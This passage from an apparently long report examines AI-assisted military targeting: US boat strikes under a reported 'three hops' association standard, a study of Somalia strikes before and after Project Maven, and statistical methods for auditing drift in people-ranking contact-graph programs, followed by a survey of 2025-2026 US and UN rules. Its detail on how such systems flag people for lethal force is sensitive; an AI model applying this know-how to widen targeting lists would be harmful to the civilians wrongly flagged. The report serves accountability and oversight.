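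The Pentagon defended the strike for days before announcing that only civilians had died, according to the Associated Press' *Pentagon admits to civilian deaths in Kabul strike* (2021). Outsiders had unusually good evidence in this case because cameras had recorded parts of Ahmadi's day and his colleagues could explain his stops. Clark needed eight months to collect comparable evidence in rural Takhar, and the military still rejected it.

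### Boat strikes and a connection three hops away

Since September 2025, US forces have attacked boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that the government accuses of carrying drugs for designated terrorist organisations. One US lawmaker said the connection to a designated group could be "as much as three hops away". This account of the government's standard is second-hand and does not define a hop.

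Suppose a boat owner hires a deckhand, and the owner's brother-in-law rents a storeroom to a member of a listed gang. The deckhand is three hops from the gang member, though neither he nor the owner need know of the gang's involvement. Analysts in the NSA's telephone programme could collect records only within three hops of a suspect. If the lawmaker's account is right, the military could use the same distance to help decide whom it may kill, even though more than 100,000 people can be within three hops of a single suspect.

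The government describes the dead as participants. After 21 strikes had killed 82 people, U.S. Southern Command published a Pentagon statement that called all of them "narco-terrorists" and presented each strike as a defence of the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, quoted by Common Dreams, said the military would sink anyone "working for a designated terrorist organization" who brought drugs to the country by boat. To fit his description, a person must both work for the group and smuggle drugs, and a connection three hops away does not establish either.

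The government may have better evidence than this about particular boats. Intelligence about the cargo, for example, could show that a crew was smuggling, and the government might use the chain of contacts only to tie the boat to a listed group. But that connection would still matter, because it would be the basis for treating a suspected smuggler as a member of an enemy force.

Outsiders can check little of this. CBS News' *Latest U.S. strike on alleged drug boat kills 3 in eastern Pacific* reports that the campaign had killed at least 211 people by June 2026. In the strike it covers, as in most of the others, the military said the boat was "transiting along known narco-trafficking routes" and gave no evidence about the vessel. A boat's route is a proxy feature, and fishermen can use the same routes as smugglers. As of late 2026, the only public evidence for the three-hop standard is a lawmaker's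 account, and the only public evidence for the identity of most of the dead is the government's word. That is not enough to show either that the crews were innocent or that the military had identified them correctly.

### Somalia before and after Project Maven

Comparing many strikes can, in principle, show more than studying a single case. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) used records kept by Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, to compare US strikes in Somalia before and after the arrival of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. The Intercept co-published the study as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

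The study mainly concerns image recognition, so it is only indirectly relevant to contact graphs. Maven's software picks out people and vehicles in drone footage. The programme was also meant to combine several kinds of data for pattern-of-life analysis, but the study does not test whether anyone in Somalia became a target because of a contact.

The journalist Katrina Manson reported that Maven reached Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years on either side of that date. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures, which are enough to calculate the deaths per strike.

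| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. This does not rule out a role for Maven, since one of its purposes was to find more targets faster. The change in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. If that share rose from 9 of 64 to about 32 of 153, the difference is 7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points.

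In March 2017, President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not hurt civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* adds that US forces could previously attack suspected members of the armed group al-Shabaab only if they threatened the United States, but could afterwards kill anyone they judged to be a member. This widened the definition of a target nine months before Maven arrived. The administration also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors.

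The looser rules began during the "before" period, so that period covers two sets of rules and the "after" period only one. Treating March to December 2017 separately would help separate the effect of the rules from that of Maven, although nine months might contain too few strikes for a clear answer. The comparison also lacked a group of similar strikes without Maven. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that establishing its role in a large enough sample is "nigh impossible".

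The study's headline is stronger than its main conclusion, which is that Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir, which supplies Maven's main software platform, told the journalists that the technology is critical to protecting civilians. The figures don't support that claim, but they can't refute it, because civilian deaths might have risen even more without Maven.

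One incident in the study comes closer to suspicion by association. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres from the compound that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. Maven reportedly found the vehicle, but someone still had to decide that it was hostile, and its closeness to the compound may have influenced that decision.

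### From single cases to an error rate

The Takhar case shows that a mistaken merger of two identities can survive months of surveillance. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people investigate strikes that already look wrong. If journalists examine 10 strikes out of 1,000 and find 8 mistakes, the error rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.8 to 99.8 percent.

In 2011 the US military told Grey and Edge that fewer than 1 percent of its kill-or-capture operations in Afghanistan harmed civilians. This figure is of little use for judging air strikes, because most of the operations were raids, which usually ended in an arrest without a shot being fired. The figure also depends on whom the military counts as a civilian.

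Leaked records from Operation Haymaker, a US campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, show how much that classification matters. According to The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush*, air strikes between January 2012 and February 2013 killed or otherwise neutralised at most 35 intended targets, while the military recorded more than 200 people as enemies killed in action. The source of the documents said that officials commonly labelled the dead as enemies until someone proved otherwise. Some of the other dead may have been fighters, and some of the 35 may have been the wrong people, so these figures don't give an error rate for identification. By its own account of Takhar, the military would have counted Amanullah's death as the successful killing of an intended target.

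In 2025, US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of possible civilian harm for its air strikes in Somalia. It had acknowledged 106 strikes there in 2026 by December 3, according to *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026).

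## Detecting and auditing drift

Investigators who work back from a death can rarely tell whether someone had lowered a threshold or widened a definition beforehand. An auditor with access to the system's files could find out, if the agency had kept the right records.

| Record | What the agency should keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Every dated version of who counts as a member, and who approved it | Judge old and new cases by the same standard |
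| Seeds | Who added each seed, when and on what evidence | Find seeds that came from the program's own output |
| Features | How the program calculates each one, and the original evidence that it separates members from others | Measure that evidence again |
| Threshold | Every value, with its date and the person who set it | Separate a lower threshold from higher scores |
| Overrides | Each name that an officer added or removed by hand, with the reason | Find changes that did not come from the scores |
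| Counts | How many people the program scored and flagged, and how many names reviewers rejected | See which changes need explaining |

The counts should include people who leave the list, because a list can stay at 5,000 names even if half of them have been replaced. Auditors could use a log of overrides to check, for example, whether an Israeli officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own authority, as he told +972 Magazine.

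The auditor also needs copies of the program and the contact graph from each date, because a log can't show whom an old version would have flagged. Storing millions of people's contacts for years is itself an intrusion. An agency could limit the harm by letting only auditors open the copies.

### Scoring the same people again

The simplest test uses a fixed reference group. On the day officials approve the system, an auditor saves the records of 2,000 people, and every later version of the program scores the same records. Because the data never change, any difference in the results must come from the program or its settings.

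Suppose the approved version flagged 40 of the 2,000 and the current version flags 90, including 36 of the original 40. A lower threshold could explain the 54 additions but not the 4 people who dropped off, because lowering a threshold never removes anyone. The seeds or the features must have changed.

In a relational classifier, each person's score depends on other people's, so the auditor has to save more than the 2,000 records: the whole graph, or at least the part close enough to affect the group's scores.

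Saved data don't include families displaced by later fighting, so the test can give a clean result while a proxy feature is failing. Running the approved version on today's data fills that gap, because only the population has changed. Operators who know who is in the reference group could also adjust the program until its results looked stable, so someone outside the unit should hold the list. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) cautions that data from one conflict may be inappropriate for building tests for another, so a reference group may not suit a different war.

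A change in the definition needs a different test, because it may not alter any score at first. Reviewers can classify 200 old case files twice, once under the original definition and once under the current one. If they count 110 people as members under the original definition and 150 under the current one, the auditor can read the files of those added to see whether they are clerks, police officers or men who left the group years ago.

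Often nobody has written down the definition officers currently use. In that case, the auditor can give reviewers only the original definition and a sample of recently approved names. If 60 of 200 names don't meet the original definition, officers are applying a different one.

Reviewers also disagree when they use the same definition. If two of them disagree about 30 of 200 files, a net difference of 10 files between two definitions could easily be due to chance. The files may also be incomplete, since an officer who opened one to record a suspicion may never have noted the person's job.

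### Checking what a feature still measures

An auditor can compare how common each feature is now with how common it was when the system was approved. This needs no labels, so an agency could do it every day. In the earlier example of displacement, the share of people who often change phones rises from about 6 percent to 50 percent, which would be easy to detect.

The same comparison would almost certainly miss fighters who learned to avoid the feature. Suppose fighters are 1 percent of the population, and the share of them who frequently change phones falls from 60 to 1 percent. The share of the whole population who do so falls only from 5.6 to 5.0 percent, but the feature has gone from strong evidence of membership to evidence against it. To catch this, the auditor needs separate figures for confirmed members and confirmed non-members, and investigators must have identified those people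 without using the feature.

Testing many features also produces false alarms. A program with 80 features, like the NSA's courier search, would show about four "significant" changes by chance at the usual 5 percent level. With data on millions of people, even trivial changes become statistically significant. It is better to decide in advance how large a change matters. For example, reviewers could commit to re-examining any feature whose multiplier on the odds of membership has halved.

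The figures may also change because the data collection has changed. If a second phone company starts supplying records, the number of recorded SIMs per person may rise overnight even though nobody has bought a new SIM.

### How much of a score comes from association

Removing links shows how much a score depends on other people. If the auditor removes the link between Idris and his cousin, Idris's only remaining contact is the shopkeeper, and his score falls from 0.6 to 0.2. The auditor can also remove each listed person's links to seeds and calculate the share of people the program would still flag. If that share falls from 60 to 20 percent between two versions, the program relies much more on association than it did before, even if the list is the same length.

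Removing one seed at a time is also worthwhile. If dropping a single phone makes 400 of 5,000 names disappear, someone should check whose phone it is. Otherwise, a mistake like the one in Takhar, where analysts took one man's phone for another's, would affect all 400.

Removing links tends to understate the effect of association, because relatives who travel together still have similar travel records. Training a new program without links doesn't solve this, because the new program may rely more on shared travel and other traces of the same family tie. The result is best treated as a minimum estimate of that effect.

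#### Placebo seeds

An auditor can also replace the real seeds with people nobody suspects, matched to them for age, district and number of contacts, and run the program with 99 such sets of placebo seeds. If a clinic's phone is on the real list and is also flagged in 60 of the placebo runs, it is on the real list at least partly because it is easy to reach from almost anywhere in the contact network.

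An auditor can also use placebo seeds to test the whole program. Suppose the auditor hides 20 known members and counts how many appear in the top 500. With the real seeds, 12 appear, and with each of 99 placebo sets, at most 5 do. If the real seeds were no more informative than the placebos, they would rank first only 1 time in 100. If a year later 7 appear with the real seeds and 6 with the best placebo set, the real seeds have lost much of their value.

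Random people are an easy comparison, however. Members of an armed group know one another and strangers mostly don't, so the real seeds could do better than random ones simply because they belong to one social circle. A harder test uses some members of another close-knit group, such as market traders, as seeds and checks whether the program finds the rest. If it finds hidden traders as easily as hidden members of the armed group, its good result shows that it can complete any social circle.

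#### Rewired graphs

An auditor can rewire the graph to test whether the program depends on who knows whom or only on how many people each person knows. The auditor picks two links at random, such as Idris–cousin and Lena–dispatcher, and swaps their ends to make Idris–dispatcher and Lena–cousin. All four people keep the same number of contacts. The auditor skips any swap that would link someone to themselves or duplicate a link, and keeps swapping until the contacts are thoroughly mixed.

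If the program recovers hidden members about as well on rewired graphs as on the real one, it was relying on the number of contacts, the weakness that Gillis and Pavlidis found in gene networks. But rewiring breaks up families and villages along with the armed group, so a program that merely detects kinship would also do much better on the real graph. A stricter version swaps only links that join the same two villages, which preserves the amount of contact between places but still can't distinguish a family from a cell within one village.

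### Reviewing random samples

None of these tests shows how many people on the list belong there. To find out, reviewers have to examine random samples of both flagged and unflagged people. The auditor should keep the review blind by mixing the two groups' files and removing every score. If possible, the auditor should also remove the contacts that produced the score, so that reviewers don't treat a call to a suspect as confirmation of the score.

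Even if a random sample contains no errors, the full list may still contain some. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. With p at 1 percent, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A sample of 300 with no errors is therefore still compatible with an error rate of about 1 percent, or 200 people on a list of 20,000. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the error rate.

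| Purpose | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| Rule out an error rate above 1 percent | 300, with no errors |
| Estimate a precision near 50 percent to within 5 points | About 385 |
| Detect a fall in precision from 90 to 80 percent | About 200 from each date |
| Detect a fall in precision from 90 to 85 percent | About 680 from each date |
| Rule out more than 1 missed member per 10,000 unflagged people | 30,000, with no members found |

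These figures use 95 percent confidence and, for the two falls, an 80 percent chance of detecting the change. They also assume that the cases are independent. If the program tends to be wrong about whole families at once, the auditor needs more cases, drawn from as many families as possible.

The last row is the most discouraging. If 980,000 people are unflagged, finding no members in a sample of 300 is still consistent with 9,800 missed members. Reviewing more people just below the threshold helps a little. Suppose reviewers sample 300 of the 10,000 people in that range and find 12 members. That suggests about 400 missed members near the threshold, but finding none in a sample of 300 from the other 970,000 people would still be consistent with 9,700 more.

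Reviewers' own mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose they recognise 95 percent of members but wrongly count 10 percent of non-members as members. In a sample of 300 unflagged people that contained no members at all, they would report about 30. An auditor can estimate both rates by adding files with known answers, and then correct the result:

true share = (reported share − wrong rate) / (right rate − wrong rate)

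The correction works well for the flagged group. If reviewers count 60 percent of the sample as members, the true share is (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10), or 59 percent. But the correction is too sensitive to the reviewers' false positive rate to be much use for the unflagged group. If reviewers count 10 percent of that sample as members and their false positive rate is 10 percent, the estimate is zero missed members. If the rate is 9 percent, the same count implies about 11,000 missed members.

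### A replay audit

A replay audit reruns old versions of the system to find out why a list has grown. Suppose a flagged group grows from 5,000 to 20,000 people in two years. During that time the agency lowered the threshold and added new kinds of seeds, while displacement changed how people used their phones. The auditor restores the old conditions one at a time and reruns the program after each step:

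1. With the old threshold, the program flags 17,000 people, so the auditor attributes 3,000 to the threshold.
2. With the old seeds as well, it flags 11,000, which attributes 6,000 to the wider seeds.
3. With the old phone data as well, it flags the original 5,000, which attributes the last 6,000 to changed behaviour.

The three figures add up to the growth of 15,000, but they depend on the order in which the auditor restores the old settings. Some people are on the list only because two changes combined. Suppose the agency lowered the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5, and the new seeds raised a man's score from 0.3 to 0.6. Restoring either the old threshold or the old seeds would remove him, so he is included in the figure for whichever one the auditor restores first.

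In this example, 2,000 people needed both the lower threshold and the new seeds, and another 2,000 needed both the new seeds and the changed behaviour. Of the remaining 11,000, the threshold alone accounts for 1,000, the seeds alone for 4,000 and behaviour alone for 6,000. The six possible orders give these results:

| Order of restoring | Threshold | Seeds | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, seeds, behaviour | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
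| Threshold, behaviour, seeds | 3,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Seeds, threshold, behaviour | 1,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Seeds, behaviour, threshold | 1,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Behaviour, threshold, seeds | 3,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Behaviour, seeds, threshold | 1,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Average | 2,000 | 6,000 | 7,000 |

An agency that preferred to blame the population could restore behaviour first and attribute 8,000 of the new names to it, while a critic could restore it last and attribute only 6,000. Averaging over all the orders removes that choice. This average is called the Shapley value, from a game theory method for dividing a joint gain among the people who produced it. Here it splits each overlapping group of 2,000 equally between the two changes responsible.

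The equal split is a convention, so the auditor should also report the overlaps. If officials learn that 2,000 people are on the list only because two changes combined, they have a reason to approve changes together instead of one by one.

The calculation needs one run for each combination of restored conditions, because the order in which the auditor restores them doesn't affect the number of people flagged. Three changes need eight runs. Ten changes would need 1,024, but averaging over a few hundred random orders, out of more than 3.6 million, would give a reasonable estimate.

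Some causes are harder to separate. If soldiers confiscate phones at checkpoints, the replay will count the extra phone changes as changed behaviour, even though the authorities caused them. People who moved into the area after the system was approved are missing from the old data, so they need a separate step. If commanders had always asked for a fixed number of names, the auditor would have to decide whether the "old threshold" means the old score or the old quota.

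A replay shows why a list grew but not which names are wrong. The 6,000 people the new seeds added might be mostly real members the first version missed, or mostly relatives of payroll clerks. Reviewers would have to sample each group separately to find out.

### When reviewers share the drifted definition

The most serious problem with auditing is that the reviewers may have drifted along with the system. If everyone in an intelligence unit has come to regard police officers as operatives, reviewers from that unit will confirm the police officers on the list as operatives, and the measured precision will be high. Reviewers may also have no correct answer to check against, because armed groups keep their membership secret and some people help them for a month and then stop.

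Auditors can check whether the standard for membership has changed by having current reviewers reclassify old files. Reviewers classify a set of files when officials approve the standard, and auditors later mix those files in with new ones. Suppose the original reviewers classified 100 people as non-members, and current reviewers classify 25 of them as members on the same evidence. The current reviewers are then using a broader standard than the one officials approved, though this doesn't settle which standard is right.

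Outside reviewers also help, especially if they receive only the written definition and must name the part of it that each person meets. They may know less about the armed group than the analysts do, and so miss the meaning of a nickname or meeting place. Having analysts and outside reviewers examine the same files would show whether they disagree about the evidence or the definition.

Evidence that investigators obtained without the program is even more valuable. For example, a captured payroll can identify members who never phoned a suspect, but it will leave out unpaid helpers and may include people who have since left.

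Reviewers should be free to mark a case as unknown when they cannot tell whether the person is a member. If they examine 300 flagged people and count 150 as members, 60 as non-members and 90 as unknown, precision is somewhere between 50 and 80 percent. Forcing every unknown case into one of the two classes would hide that range. A rise in unknown cases from 30 to 90 between two audits would mean that the program was flagging people on whom the agency had less evidence.

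Rescoring and replay avoid much of the problem because they don't require knowing anyone's true status. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that a system now selects different people than it did at approval, even when nobody knows how many of them belong to the armed group.

### Who could carry out an audit

Before a military adopts a system, a lawyer can ask for the definition, the test results and the limits on use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, though the Pentagon has its own rules on legal review. Such reviews normally take place before a system is used, and so before it has had time to drift. A government may also decide that a program for ranking people is not a weapon.

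Human Rights Watch gives a legal reason for retesting. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify targets, and the organisation argues that they can't do so without knowing how a system behaves and how its behaviour may change over time. If so, a commander who relies on last year's accuracy figure after someone has lowered the threshold may not have the information the law requires.

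Military testing offices are best placed to run a replay because they have security clearances, technical staff and a right to ask for data, though they belong to the same department as the people they test. Inspectors general can demand files and interview staff once a system is in use, as Chicago's inspector general did, but they would probably need statisticians for tests such as placebo seeds.

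Courts can order a government to produce evidence, but only if someone brings a case, and most flagged people never learn that a program has flagged them. The two journalists who sued over an alleged US kill list did not get to test the evidence. Investigators outside government seldom see a person's score, but they can establish who a dead person was without relying on the agency's files, which provides the independent cases that an internal audit lacks. US Africa Command made this harder in 2025 when it stopped publishing its assessments of possible civilian harm.

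An audit is still needed when an officer approves each name, because the officer sees one person at a time and drift appears in the difference between this year's list and last year's. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a hearing on September 16, 2026, told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions.

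### Rules and proposals in 2025 and 2026

None of the main US rules and proposals of this period clearly requires a new review whenever a program that ranks people gets a new definition or threshold. The closest is the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last updated in January 2023. It requires senior officials to review an approved autonomous weapon again if its algorithms or intended targets come to differ substantially from those they approved.

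That rule would apply to an openly declared change of target, but it might not apply to a series of changes that are each too small to count as substantial. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive senior review in cases of "urgent military need", as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes. Officials may seldom have used the procedure. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it.

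The larger gap is in what the directive covers. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets by itself. A program like the one that flagged Idris only passes names to people. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials still think of drones and munitions when they apply the definition, and that it should extend to software that selects targets and directs force. But CSIS would keep the condition that no human operator intervenes, so the definition would still exclude software that ranks people for an officer's approval.

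Tan (2026) notes in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that some weapons that could act autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because policy restricts how troops use them. A new order could therefore change what such a weapon does without any change to its software.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing AI in national security within 120 days. The yearly review applies to the policy, so it would not require anyone to re-examine a particular system's seeds or threshold.

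A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid rewrite. He asked how the Pentagon would limit them if the new version shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026).

According to the Congressional Research Service, US law requires the defense secretary to notify Congress of any change to the directive within 30 days, describe it and explain the reasons. A similar rule for changes to each targeting system's definition and threshold would give auditors much of what they need, though the notices would probably have to be classified.

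#### Bills in Congress

Two Senate bills from June 2026 come closer to addressing drift. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced one of them, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would require the Pentagon, before fielding a system, to have a way to identify changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could make the system act against its intended purpose. Displacement changes the data inputs, and a wider definition changes the use, so a strict reading would cover both. The bill also provides for further testing after changes to a system's design or environment.

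Each approval under the Coons–Reed bill would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". A flagged group that grew by 10 percent a quarter would more than triple in that time. The bill applies to AI capabilities as well as weapons, but exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon could argue that this exemption covers a ranking program.

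The bill also sorts AI capabilities into two risk levels. A capability belongs in the higher level if it uses data protected by certain US privacy laws or if its failure would severely affect the mission. The criteria do not include the danger to a foreigner whom a program wrongly flags.

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* has stronger record-keeping requirements. Systems would have to keep their target selection data, decision logic and records of operators' actions so that reviewers could examine an attack afterwards. If "decision logic" includes the threshold, this would preserve several of the records an audit needs, although the bill doesn't mention seeds or dated definitions. The requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

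Kelly's bill would also create a central store of incident reports, modelled on aviation safety. It would include cases in which a system selected a target that the commander did not intend, even if nobody attacked it. Auditors could get confirmed errors from these near misses without anyone having been killed. The bill would require new tests after any significant software update or change in operating environment, but only for weapons that can select and engage targets without human supervision. Even for those weapons, lowering a threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 might not count as a significant update, since it can mean changing one number.

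Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that on June 10 the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of both bills into its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft included the provisions for target-selection records and an incident repository. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

In one respect, though, the House text is a better fit for programs that score people. It calls for guidelines on AI that would "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including the development of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A list of names for officers to approve would fit that description. But the Pentagon would write the guidelines, and could decide that a new threshold does not require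 a review. Price (2026) reports in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards in late October.

The Senate draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would do most of the testing, responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected in realistic conditions. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, according to Liang. Replays and blind reviews take skilled people a long time, so the office would struggle to carry out its new duties after such a cut.

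#### The United Nations and other countries

On December 1, 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 on military AI, which led to informal exchanges among governments and other organisations in Geneva in June 2026. For that meeting, Human Rights Watch proposed a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until governments put safeguards in place. It also asked governments to develop common practices for testing, legal review, auditing and review after attacks. These proposals do not bind any military. Human Rights Watch considers earlier international declarations on military AI to have mostly been broad appeals to responsibility.

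Armies are shortening the time available for checks. During a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, British forces tested ASGARD, a prototype that, according to its developers, cuts the time between finding a target and attacking it from hours or days to minutes. At that speed, nobody could run a replay between attacks, so reviewers would have to run replays on a fixed schedule or whenever someone changed a setting.

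Israel's published rules do not set a schedule for reviews. The IDF states that the procedure its analysts follow is "reviewed and updated as needed" and that Lavender's data are regularly updated and verified. In that statement, the IDF does not say who verifies the data or what kind of change would lead to a review, and it describes no audit by anyone outside the military.
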